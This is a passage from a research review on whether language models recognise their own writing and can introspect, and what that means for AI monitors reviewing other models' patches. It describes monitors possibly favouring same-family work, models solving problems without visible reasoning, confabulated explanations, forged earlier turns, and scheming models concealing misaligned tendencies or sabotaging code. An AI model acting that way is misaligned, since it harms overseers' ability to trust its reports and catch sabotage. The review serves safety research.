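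In their written reasoning, the 2025 models often ranked GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as top-tier and attributed good writing to them. This looks like a variant of what Davidson and colleagues saw in 2024 models, which picked the best answer as their own. GLM showed both patterns, since it sometimes identified itself as Claude and then attributed good writing to itself.

### Finding another model's words in one's own story

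In another kind of test, a model looks for the parts of a text that it did not write. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had a model write a story and then had a model, often a different one, alter part of it. The model that wrote the story then had to find the altered part. Across six frontier models and 36,000 stories, accuracy was consistently above chance.

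How well models detected each other's edits varied greatly between pairs, and the ability was not always mutual. One model might easily detect a second model's edits while the second struggled to detect the first's. Edits were harder to detect in longer stories and near the beginning or end of a story.

The design resembles a real problem, in which someone tampers with a model's earlier work. But the model doesn't need to know its own style to find the change, because any careful reader may notice that a sentence clashes with its neighbours. This could also explain why changes at the edges of a story, which have neighbours on only one side, were harder to catch. Comparing the model that wrote the story with other models searching the same story would help separate self-recognition from good proofreading.

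### Why the results disagree

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) investigated the disagreement directly in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* by running the same 21 models through several experimental designs. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The models answered 250 prompts that called for summaries, conversation, replies to sensitive questions or code. Each model then tried to tell its own answers from other models' answers, shown either in pairs or one at a time. The answers appeared either in a user's message or in the model's own earlier turns.

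When the user's message contained a pair of texts, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored around 80 percent or higher on all four kinds of text, and Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 95 percent on summaries. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored below chance on several kinds. With single texts, most models dropped towards 50 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to eighth. A test of Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore show strong self-recognition or almost none, depending on whether it used pairs or single texts.

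A pair gives the judge about twice as much text as a single answer and lets it compare the two directly. A judge that is stronger than its rival can also score well by choosing the better answer. To measure this second effect, St. Amand and colleagues used Elo scores from Arena, a leaderboard built on people's votes between two models' answers. For pairs in a user's message, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points by which the judge outranked its rival. This is close to the 14 points that a judge would gain by simply sharing people's taste, since the Elo formula predicts that people prefer the stronger of two models 64 percent of the time when the gap is 100 points.

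The gap in Elo explained only about a quarter to a third of the variation in a judge's accuracy, so taste doesn't fully account for the results. The same analysis estimates how accurate each judge would be against an equally rated rival. The table shows some of these estimates as percentages, where 50 is chance.

| Judge | Pair, in user's message | Single text, in user's message | Pair, in judge's earlier turns | Single text, in judge's earlier turn |
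|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72 | 62 | 79 | 54 |
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78 | 51 | 72 | 52 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53 | 60 | 52 | 49 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 52 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44 | 46 | 51 | 51 |
| Average of all judges | 60 | 54 | 60 | 52 |

Some models evidently recognise something besides quality, and Claude Opus 4.1 does so in every column. But a monitor usually sees one piece of work at a time, and when these judges saw single texts from equally rated rivals, none came near the 75 percent balanced accuracy of the monitor in the worked example. Even these results may overstate the judges' accuracy, because two models with the same overall rating can still differ in how well they write code or how long their answers are, and St. Amand and colleagues did not control for length or correctness.

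Accuracy also depends on the kind of text. When shown one text at a time, Claude Opus 4.1 identified its own writing well in summaries, conversation and sensitive questions, but much less well in code, which is what a patch reviewer has to read.

Length and formatting explain some of the remaining disagreement. Davidson and colleagues removed answers that contained a model's name but left in greetings and soft refusals, which helped models recognize their own answers. Length can also help, as it did for Ackerman and Panickssery's model. Bai and colleagues set a target length and asked for essays and explanations, which leave less room for greetings and refusals. Anyone who wants to know how a monitor will behave should therefore test it on the texts it will receive, without removing such cues.

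### Inability or reluctance

A model that answers "no" when asked whether it wrote a text may not recognise the text, or may tend to avoid claiming authorship. GPT-5 was one of four models that almost never claimed a text in Bai and colleagues' yes/no test, and its wariness of claiming authorship without certainty suggests the second explanation. Bai and colleagues mention the possibility that companies train their models to avoid such claims so that the models don't appear conscious.

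The wording may also have led models to answer "no". They were asked "Did you generate this text?" in a new conversation, with no hint of where the text came from. A model that takes "you" to mean the current session would be correct to answer "no" every time. This reading is quite plausible, given Hao and Ho's finding that released models almost never accept another deployment as themselves. St. Amand and colleagues avoided some of the ambiguity. For pairs, they told the judge that it had produced one of the two responses in another conversation, and for single texts, that half of the pool was its own.

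However, at least on short essays and without examples to study, these models failed to name authors mostly because they were unable to, not because they were reluctant to name themselves. Other models wrote nine-tenths of those texts, so a model that knew every style but refused to name itself would have scored 90 percent. The actual scores were about 10 percent, and reminding the models beforehand that one of the ten models had written the text barely helped.

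The single-text results from St. Amand and colleagues are harder to interpret because they are balanced accuracies. A model that always answers "no" scores exactly 50 percent, whether it recognises none of its own writing or recognises all of it and doesn't report it. Telling these cases apart requires examining how the model produces its answers.

Some evidence suggests that models have information about authorship that their answers don't reveal. G. and Lindsey measured a drop in entropy when Llama read its own answers, and the drop appeared in all five chat models they compared. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion weights. At around 70 billion, it was 0.1 to 0.4 nats, equivalent to cutting the number of plausible next tokens by 10 to 33 percent. Larger models thus react more strongly to their own text, though they may not be able to use that reaction to identify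 it correctly.

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that 13 of 25 open-weight models represent the message in their own turn differently from the rest of the conversation. This is weaker evidence that models can identify their own writing, because the difference could come from the message's position alone.

Training can also teach models to recognize their own writing. St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on a small set of examples with the correct answers. Training on one test design generally improved recognition on the others, for example from pairs of texts to single texts. The researchers could just as easily train a model to claim another model's writing. They trained Qwen 3.0 30B to treat texts by GPT-OSS 120B as its own, using only conversational answers, and its rate of correct "claims" rose by 75 points on summaries and 95 points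 on sensitive questions. Such a model learns to attach the label "mine" to a style, which needn't be its own. A developer could therefore strengthen or suppress self-recognition with little effort, perhaps without intending to.

### Recognising the developer but not the model

At least part of the negative result from 2025 no longer holds for the models of late 2026. Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 developers. They gave five recent models one text at a time and asked them to name the developer and exact model that produced it, without a list of options. The figures are percentages of texts.

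| Judge | Right developer, for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right developer, for texts from eight others | Right exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mostly answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic", much as the 2025 models had. The other three models almost never confused the three largest developers with one another.

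Nobody asked the judges whether a text was theirs, so this is not quite a test of self-recognition. Fable 5.2 came out after all 34 of the models it judged, so it never saw its own writing. Still, a model that can identify itself as a Claude model and distinguish Claude's prose from everyone else's could conclude that a text came from its own family. The test doesn't show whether it would say so if asked, or draw that conclusion unprompted while checking for something else. Desai and colleagues had each judge list its observations and weigh them before answering, and a monitor looking for security holes has no reason to do that.

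Models can rarely name the exact model that wrote a text if that model is new. Opus 5.5 named the right model for about half of the texts by the three oldest models, which came out before mid-2025, and for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. Fable 5.2 correctly identified one of 1,792 texts from those 24. Both tended to name an older model from the same developer instead. A model can learn which style goes with which name only from text written after the name became public, and by then its own training is usually over. In Bai and colleagues' test, GPT-5 likewise dismissed "gpt-5" on the list of candidates as a model that OpenAI had not yet released. Any test that requires a model to pick its own name will therefore miss a model that recognizes its own style but attributes it to its predecessor.

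For monitoring, identifying a model's family may matter more than identifying the exact model, and the best judges systematically get the family wrong for some models. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed to Claude at least 89 percent of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Desai and colleagues connect this with reports that the companies behind the two models trained on Claude's outputs, which would pass on some of Claude's style. If a Claude monitor were more lenient toward work it attributed to Claude, it would probably be more lenient toward these two models as well, and a company that paired it with one of them to get an independent check might not get one.

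## What signal a model uses to tell its own writing apart

Claude Opus 4.1 could pick out its own text even when people rated the alternatives equally highly, so it must have used something other than quality. There are three main candidates. A model might use surface cues, such as length, layout or favourite words. Its own text might be familiar to it, meaning that it can easily predict each word. Or it might form an internal representation of "mine", a pattern of network activity that stands for its own authorship and affects its answer.

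These explanations can overlap. A greeting that a model uses often is a surface cue, is easy for the model to predict, and might also activate such a representation. The difference still matters because a company that wanted to hide a patch's author from the reviewer could reformat the code if the reviewer relied on layout, but would have to change much more if the reviewer relied on predictability.

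### Surface cues

A model's text contains many clues to which model wrote it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier, a separate network that sorts texts, on 10,000 responses from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifier correctly identified the source of 97.1 percent of new responses, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

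Length and layout explain little of the classifier's accuracy. On responses from four smaller open models, it was 96.3 percent accurate when the format was unrestricted, 93.0 percent when the models had to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4 percent when they had to use plain text. Shuffling the words of each response barely lowered accuracy, so word choice carries much of the signal. Accuracy also stayed above 90 percent after another model rephrased or translated the responses. If the same holds for code, having a second model rewrite a patch might not hide which model wrote the original.

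The classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples and had no writing of its own to recognise. Its success shows that the cues exist, but not that a model can use them to recognise its own writing. The ten models that Bai and colleagues tested presumably left similar cues in their essays, but they still could not tell which model had written each one.

### Familiarity

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a particular model. For a text of *n* tokens, let *p*₁ be the probability that the model gave to the first token, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second token after reading the first, and so on. Then:

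perplexity = exp[ −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n* ]

If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. If every token has a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. A single unlikely token can raise the perplexity considerably. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.5 and one has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is about 3.7.

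A model's own text tends to score low because the model drew the tokens according to these same probabilities, so likely ones came up most often. Another author has different habits and will sometimes choose a word to which the model gives a low probability.

However, text by other authors can have even lower perplexity than a model's own. Suppose that at every step a model gives one word a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.25 each. A long text it writes will have a perplexity of about 2.8, while an author who always uses the likeliest word will produce one with a perplexity of 2. Clichés and famous passages can be more predictable to a model than its own prose.

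Perplexity also depends on what else the model can see. *LLM Self-Recognition* compared short news summaries by several small models with summaries by people. When Llama 3.1 8B could see the original request, its perplexity separated model summaries from human ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. Without the request, the AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than chance. For Ministral 3 8B it fell to 0.32 because the human summaries were usually more predictable, and the paper suggests that the model may have seen some of them in training. A reviewer that receives a patch without the instructions behind it would have a similar problem.

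Low perplexity is therefore not enough for recognition. Software can calculate a text's perplexity under a given model, but the model may or may not use it when asked who wrote the text.

### What Llama 3 8B could recognise

Ackerman and Panickssery tried to separate these explanations in Llama3-8b-Instruct, the chat version of a small model from 2024. The model wrote four kinds of text: highlights of CNN articles, one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, answers about Wikipedia articles, and continuations of passages from sources such as Reddit and the EU's AI Act. Each kind had about 1,000 texts, each with a human-written counterpart. They also used texts from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and older Llama models for comparison.

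In the paired test, the model also saw the source article or passage and the writer's instructions. It correctly picked out its own writing about 66 to 73 percent of the time when the other text was human-written and the same length.

When the texts were trimmed to equal length, the model lost most of its ability to tell its writing from other AI models', but the effect on telling it from human writing varied by dataset. The model tended to pick the longer text as its own, which had helped it with news summaries because its summaries were typically 1.5 times as long as the human ones. Trimming improved its accuracy on the Wikipedia answers, probably because the human answers were longer and it had mistaken them for its own.

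A model's knowledge that it tends to write long summaries is a kind of self-knowledge, so its use of length should not be dismissed as a flaw in the test. The base model also used the difference in length, but it wrongly attributed the longer text to another writer. The chat model may have learned from its post-training to attribute the longer text to itself.

The single-text test was harder. The table shows how often the model gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the human text, so random guessing would give 50 percent.

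| Kind of text | Chat model | Base model | Chat model, shown only the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN highlights | 57.2 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| BBC summaries | 61.0 | 50.3 | 40.6 |
| Answers about Wikipedia articles | 52.3 | 49.5 | 52.2 |
| Continuations | 65.8 | 48.5 | 65.6 |

The chat model beat chance on three of the four kinds of text when it could see the source and the instructions. It did just as well without them on the continuations, which ran to about 400 tokens, so the text alone contained enough clues. A 25-word summary contains far fewer clues, and seeing the article probably helped there because the model could compare the facts in the summary with the ones it would have picked.

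Llama 3 8B apparently made little use of perplexity in these judgments. In 99 percent of the pairs of continuations, the model's own text had the lower perplexity, so always choosing the more predictable text would have been almost perfect. The model did far worse. Across all the comparisons in the paired test, the correlation between relative perplexity and the model's answers never exceeded 0.16, and it was close to zero when the other text was human-written.

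Ackerman and Panickssery take the base model's failure as a sign that recognition comes from experience with the model's own outputs during post-training. But a base model is also bad at answering questions, so it might have had the information and failed to report it. G. and Lindsey avoided this problem by measuring entropy, which doesn't require the model to answer anything. They used OLMo-3 32B, whose developers published versions from several stages of training. The base version showed essentially no drop in entropy on its own text. After training on example dialogues, a drop appeared, but only in the assistant's turn. After further training on preferred and rejected answers, it appeared wherever the text was placed. Post-training therefore seems to create some sensitivity to a model's own text, although in this experiment G. and Lindsey did not ask the model who wrote the text.

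### A direction for "I wrote this"

A network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them at each layer. A direction is a particular pattern of change across those numbers. Researchers can add a direction to the activations, which is called steering, or they can remove it. For example, if the activations were (3, 4) and the direction were (1, 0), adding the direction at strength 2 would give (5, 4), and removing it would give (0, 4).

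Ackerman and Panickssery looked for a direction connected with authorship in four steps:

1. They collected 734 pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a human, that the model had already judged correctly and with high confidence.
2. They asked about each text again, now as a choice between answers such as "Me" and "Someone else", and kept the 290 pairs on which the model was right about both texts.
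3. They averaged the activations for the model's own texts, did the same for the human texts, and subtracted one average from the other.
4. They removed the part of the difference that came merely from being about to write a particular answer, such as "A", "Yes" or "I".

A tool that translates activations into words linked one end of the resulting direction to "my" and "I", and the other to "their" and "other".

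Adding the direction at moderate strength around the middle of the network made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. Adding it also changed answers to open-ended questions. When shown a news report about election lawsuits, the steered model answered, "I think that I wrote this!", while the unsteered model guessed that a journalist had written it.

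Steering a model along a direction can make it claim authorship, but a strong enough push might force an answer that the model normally reaches another way. Removing the direction is a better test of whether the model relies on it. When Ackerman and Panickssery did this, the share of texts that the model claimed fell from about 50 percent to under 30 percent. Its answers on unrelated tasks did not change, so the direction was not just a general tendency to say yes. However, the claims fell regardless of who had written the text. This shows that the direction affects how often the model claims texts, which is different from how accurately it identifies its own.

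In another experiment, the researchers changed how the model read a text by adding the direction to every token of that text, but not at the point where the model answers. This made the model more likely to claim the text as its own. It also worked in the paired test, where the possible answers are "1" and "2" and neither means "me", so the direction could not have worked simply by promoting a word. This is the best evidence that the model uses something like a representation of "mine" when it judges a text.

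Under normal conditions, the direction explains only a small part of how the model recognizes its own writing. On the continuations, the model was slightly more likely to claim its own text when that text activated the direction more strongly. The correlation was 0.11, which accounts for about 1 percent of the variation. Removing the direction from the text made the model less confident in the right answer in 53 to 58 percent of trials, where 50 percent would mean no effect.

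The direction may also represent something broader than authorship. When asked who Optimus Prime is, the steered model chose "I am". The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, while those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical. The direction may partly represent "this sounds like a chat assistant", which would fit the model's difficulty in telling its own writing from that of other assistants. If so, the model might be less likely to identify code as its own, though Ackerman and Panickssery did not test code.

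### Later work on other models

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, studied three models with about 8 billion weights each, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. When shown one text at a time, the models averaged between 39 and 49 percent accuracy at telling whether it was their own. The researchers then used labelled examples to find two sets of directions in a model's activations, one typical of its own texts and one typical of another author's. They assigned each new text to the set that its activations matched better, then edited the activations to make the model's answer match. Average accuracy rose to 83 percent for Qwen, 66 percent for Llama and 88 percent for DeepSeek.

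Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models were already aware of authorship and lost that information when they turned their activations into a word. Possibly, though, the added procedure recognises the author and the model does not, which would be a simpler explanation. A model's activations contain a lot of information about whatever it reads, so a method trained on labelled examples can identify the author from them, much as Sun and colleagues did from the text alone. The procedure was also much better at telling Qwen's text from a human's (99.5 percent) than from Llama's (66 percent).

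The same caution applies to *LLM Self-Recognition*, where a simple classifier trained on Llama 3.1 8B's activations reached an AUROC of 0.99 without the original request. Perplexity had failed under that condition, so the activations contain other useful information. But the comparison was again with human text, and the classifier's success doesn't show that the model itself uses this information.

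*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) examined a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When asked who had written a one-sentence summary, the model gave "Me" an average probability of 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for human ones. The probability was about as high for summaries by the base model as for its own, so the Instruct model may recognise text it could have written rather than text it did write.

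Familiarity played a larger part in the 70B model than in the 8B model, but its effect wasn't simple. The 70B model could very easily predict famous passages, such as lines from Shakespeare, yet it almost never claimed to have written them. G. then had the model write summaries as various characters and asked the ordinary assistant whether it had written them. The assistant usually claimed the librarian's summaries and rejected the pirate's. Across 22 characters, the more the assistant's uncertainty about the next word exceeded the model's uncertainty when playing the character, the fewer summaries the assistant claimed (a correlation of −0.81).

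One possible explanation is that the model compares how likely the text would be if the model wrote it with how likely it would be if somebody else did. If a word has a probability of 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, it multiplies the odds that the model is the author by 5. Three such words multiply them by 125. A word in a famous speech might have a probability of 0.99 in both cases, which leaves the odds unchanged. On this account, familiarity counts as evidence only when the text is more predictable in one case than in the other.

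This remains a hypothesis. When the model judged texts in character as a pirate or a dragon, it seemed to compare itself with the ordinary assistant. G. tried 22 characters and the base model but could not find what the model was comparing itself with when it judged as the assistant.

G. also steered the 70B model along a direction related to its uncertainty. A strong push one way made it claim nearly every summary as its own, and a push the other way made it reject nearly all of them. Most of this effect came from steering at the tokens before the summary. Steering in either direction at only the summary's own tokens made the model less likely to claim its own work. This is hard to explain if the model only checks how predictable each word of the summary is. G. could not work out the full mechanism and suspects that several signals contribute.

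A model can also use different signals for different tasks. G. and Lindsey found that the drop in entropy on a model's own text and its explicit reports of a prefill rely on separate mechanisms. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a model comparing text with its prior intentions. A model reviewing a patch in a fresh conversation cannot make that comparison, because that copy never planned the patch.

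### From one small model to current ones

The experiments on Llama 3 8B show that a model can recognise some of its own writing without relying on length or perplexity, and that a single direction can control whether it claims a text as its own. They cannot show how common this is in other models. Ackerman and Panickssery expected their findings to extend to larger models, and in a small test Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than Llama on the Wikipedia answers. But Bai and colleagues tested ten models, most of them newer and larger than Llama 3 8B, and they mostly failed. In September 2026, *Strangers to Themselves* still described whether models recognise their own text as contested.

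Current models may not use the same signals. The 8B model largely ignored predictability, while the 70B model appeared to use it in comparison with an alternative. Both are old by the standards of late 2026, and G. and Lindsey say that their own models were well behind the frontier. They also note that their prompts were simple, whereas an agent's transcript mixes its own words with files, search results and tool output. A monitor has to read such transcripts. Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on closed models such as Claude or GPT, because the experiments require access to the activations.

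Developers have that access, and Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that they could subtract the direction from incoming text to make a model less likely to mistake a forged earlier answer for its own. A developer could also test a monitor by adding the direction to a patch, then subtracting it, and checking whether the safety rating changes while the code stays the same. A change would suggest that classifying a patch as its own affects the monitor's judgment. If the rating stayed the same, the monitor might still favour familiar text without identifying who wrote it, as Wataoka and colleagues found in model judges (cited by G. and Lindsey).

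## Whether models can report on their own internal states and tendencies

A developer who distrusts a patch can read the code or question the AI agent that wrote it. If the agent tends to cut corners when tests are hard to pass, an honest answer about that would help the developer decide where to look. But an agent that doesn't know its own tendencies can only guess at them, even if its answers sound sincere. A model that does know its tendencies could also conceal them more effectively, because it would know what might reveal them.

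Honest answers become more valuable as models write down less of their thinking. The UK government's AI Security Institute concluded from its pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A Chinese news report on those tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

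### Planting a concept

Nobody normally knows what state a model is in, so nobody can check what it reports about that state. In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, devised a way around this, as Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) recounts. Lindsey created the state artificially and then asked the model about it. The method, concept injection, is a form of steering, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes these steps:

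1. Lindsey asked a model to talk about one of 50 random words, such as "dust" or "poetry", and recorded its activations just before the answer began.
2. Subtracting the average activations for other words left a direction that represents that one concept.
3. The model then read a prompt explaining that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its network. The prompt asked whether it noticed one and, if so, what it was about.
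4. From the end of the prompt until the answer was complete, Lindsey added the direction to the activations at one layer.
5. A second model graded the answer. To succeed, the answer had to be coherent, say yes, name the right concept and report the injection before mentioning the word.

The model must report the injection first, which excludes cases in which it learns about its state by reading its own output. In one such case, the model denied any injected thought, said its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then noticed that something was odd.

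Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength.

| Models | Reported and named the planted concept | Reported a concept when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | about 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Seven other released Claude models | less often | 0 in 100 trials |
| Versions trained to avoid refusing | varied | often, in some versions |
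| Base models | no more often than they raised false alarms | fairly often |

The absence of false alarms is impressive but less conclusive than it looks. A model with a 3 percent false-alarm rate would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing none in 100 trials.

The injection had to be the right strength for the model to detect it. The model usually failed to detect a weak injection, and when the injection was very strong, the concept dominated the answer. With "vegetables" injected, for example, the model responded that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At strengths in between, the model sometimes reported no injected thought while still showing the injection's effects, as when it added that the ocean remained calm.

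To test whether steering simply made the model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey planted the same concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. But its success did depend on the explanation in the prompt. When the question was only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept. This experiment therefore gives little reason to expect an agent to volunteer that something is wrong, as a developer would want.

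### Disowning a word

Lindsey also tested whether models use such information without being asked to introspect. The model had to read a sentence and answer with the word that came to mind, but Lindsey prefilled its reply with a random word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically said it was an accident.

A model could judge whether it chose a prefilled word by rereading the conversation and working out what it would have said, or by checking a trace in its activations of what it had been about to say. To find out which, Lindsey repeated the experiment but planted the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, before the prefilled reply. The visible text was the same, but Opus 4.1 was now much more likely to accept "bread" as its own choice, and it made up a reason why the word had come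 to mind.

Three controls, run on 50 pairs of sentences and words, supported this interpretation. Planting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, and neither did planting the matching concept after the prefilled word, during the user's follow-up question. The model could also still copy the original sentence word for word, so the planted concept had not overwritten what it read. The model seems to have checked the word against an earlier internal state, though that state could be anything from its reading of the sentence to a finished plan to say something. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and many other Claude models showed it to some degree.

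The most troubling part for monitoring is that the model invented a reason for a word choice it had not made, and sometimes stated that reason with confidence. An agent could likewise give a sincere but wrong explanation of why it ran a dangerous command.

The experiment also used an easy case, because "bread" stands out after an unrelated sentence. The models Wang and colleagues tested often failed to flag an inserted opinion that was more plausible in context. A random word is also a poor substitute for a forged patch, which an attacker would try to make look natural.

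### A signal that the answer hides

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, ran a stricter version of Lindsey's injection test on an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They injected one of nine concepts, such as cats, love or death, while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation. They had fixed the text of that exchange in advance, so the concept could not show up in the model's words. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether a concept had been injected. Any sign of the concept had to come from the stored results of the model's earlier processing, which software keeps to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token.

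When the researchers simply asked, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent without one. They then added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier internal states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the probability of "yes" was 39.9 percent after an injection and 0.8 percent without one. The detection rate therefore rose by almost 40 points, while the false positive rate rose by 0.6 points.

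Whether such an alarm is useful depends on how common tampering is. Suppose someone tampers with 100 of 10,000 conversations. The model would answer "yes" in about 40 of the 100 and in about 79 of the other 9,900, so only a third of its alarms would be genuine.

The document was accurate, but that does not seem to be why it helped. The researchers also tried a false description of the tampering, which said they had fine-tuned the model's weights towards a concept, and a vague one, which asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent, where 50 is chance.

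| How the prompt described the tampering | No document | Explanatory document | Best result with any other document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately | 50 | 70 | 57 |
| Falsely | about 52 | 84 | 61 |
| Vaguely | 68 | 72 to 84 | 84 |

The model did better with the false description than with the true one, and with the vague description it did best when given meaningless filler text. It evidently did not detect what the researchers had done to it. The effect of the document also varied between models. Qwen2.5-72B reached 89 percent with the accurate description and the document, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 75 percent without the document to 38 percent with it, worse than guessing.

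Control questions gave mixed results. Injecting a concept barely changed the answers to plain factual questions, such as whether water contains hydrogen. But it shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 26 percentage points on trick questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, answers to these questions shifted more than answers to the questions about injection. Some of the effect may therefore arise because injection changes uncertain answers in general.

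Unsettled answers would not, however, reveal which concept the researchers had planted. Under the best prompt, activations near the end of the network pointed to "programming" 99.9 percent of the time when that was the planted concept, and to "death" 89 percent of the time when that was planted, but they never identified cats or bread. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues summarise these results as mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and the model's choice supplied 1.66 bits. The remaining 1.51 bits of uncertainty are equivalent to having about three equally likely concepts left to choose from.

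The signal was much stronger inside the network than in the answer. When the researchers translated the activations at each of the 64 layers into words, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100 percent at around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The reluctance that makes self-recognition hard to measure could weaken a signal in a similar way. A developer who can read the activations might learn more from them than from the model's answer, at least once tests have shown which internal signals are reliable.

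### Introspection or a sense that something is wrong

A model could pass many of these tests by detecting that something is unusual, without recognising that the unusual thing is its own internal state. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a test of introspection must be impossible to solve from clues in the input, and must require the model to represent its own state as a state, not just be affected by it. They then re-examined two kinds of experiment.

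In one type of experiment, models learn from examples to predict labels that researchers have derived from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input text did just as well, so those results do not show that a model has examined its own internal states. In another type, models must detect tampering with their internal states. The models could not reliably distinguish tampering from changes to the text they were reading, which suggests that they were detecting anomalies in general.

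Some of Lindsey's results fit that explanation. Random directions, which represent no particular concept, also led Opus 4.1 to report an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials, although they had to be much stronger. The words it claimed to notice followed no pattern. Lindsey also acknowledges that the experiments do not directly show that the model represents its own state as a state. In Qwen, by contrast, random noise of the same size as a real concept had almost no effect, so these models detect something more specific than a disturbance of a certain size.

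In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a stricter definition. A model introspects only if its way of learning about its internal state is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models about their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly tokens are drawn. The models could seem to introspect under a looser definition but fail this one. For example, if a model concludes from its own erratic prose that its temperature is high, a monitor could read the same prose and reach the same conclusion.

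In December, Shiller (2026) re-examined a year of this research in *LLM Introspection*, repeating existing experiments on a wide range of models and testing how far explanations without introspection could account for the results. The results are complicated by the fact that a model's concept of an AI may lead it to deny having mental states, whatever is happening in its network. Shiller calls the overall picture "fairly messy" and concludes that factors other than introspection explain much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it.

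That conclusion mainly concerns open-weight models. The most plausible candidates for real introspection are closed models, which outsiders cannot steer, and Shiller argues that researchers with special access must now show that these models are different from open-weight ones. Opus 4.1's lack of false alarms and its unchanged answers to unrelated questions are evidence of a difference, but a good anomaly detector could also explain both. Such a detector could still be useful for security, since an agent that detects tampering can raise an alarm, but it would not reveal whether the agent tends to sabotage code.

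### Knowing one's own tendencies

Researchers can also use fine-tuning to give a model a tendency, then ask the model about it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risk-seeking choices that never described the behaviour. According to Lindsey, the models called themselves risk-seeking when asked about their predisposition. Lindsey also summarises work by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes, much as a person choosing a flat might care twice as much about rent as about size. The models could report those weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved their reports.

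Models' self-reports can extend to harmful tendencies. Vaugrante and colleagues (2026) found that misaligned models, which had picked up harmful behaviour in training, rated themselves as harmful. A simple questionnaire might therefore detect a misaligned model that has no reason to hide its misalignment. This check is useful but easy to defeat, since a scheming model would have such a reason.

A model may also describe a tendency correctly without examining itself. If training strengthens everything connected with risk, it could make the model more likely both to take risky bets and to use the word "risk-seeking". This might not matter for monitoring as long as the reports stay accurate, but monitors couldn't rely on such reports to reveal tendencies that lack a simple label.

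In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (ICLR 2026), Ackerman, who also worked on the Llama 3 8B experiments, tested whether models could act on knowledge about themselves, without relying on their self-descriptions. For instance, a model could hand over questions that it was likely to get wrong. Models showed a limited ability to use such self-knowledge.

Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. According to Lindsey's review of earlier work, these models did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour, which looked like privileged access. A later study by Song and colleagues disputed this, finding that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model's advantage in predicting itself was no larger than expected from this similarity.

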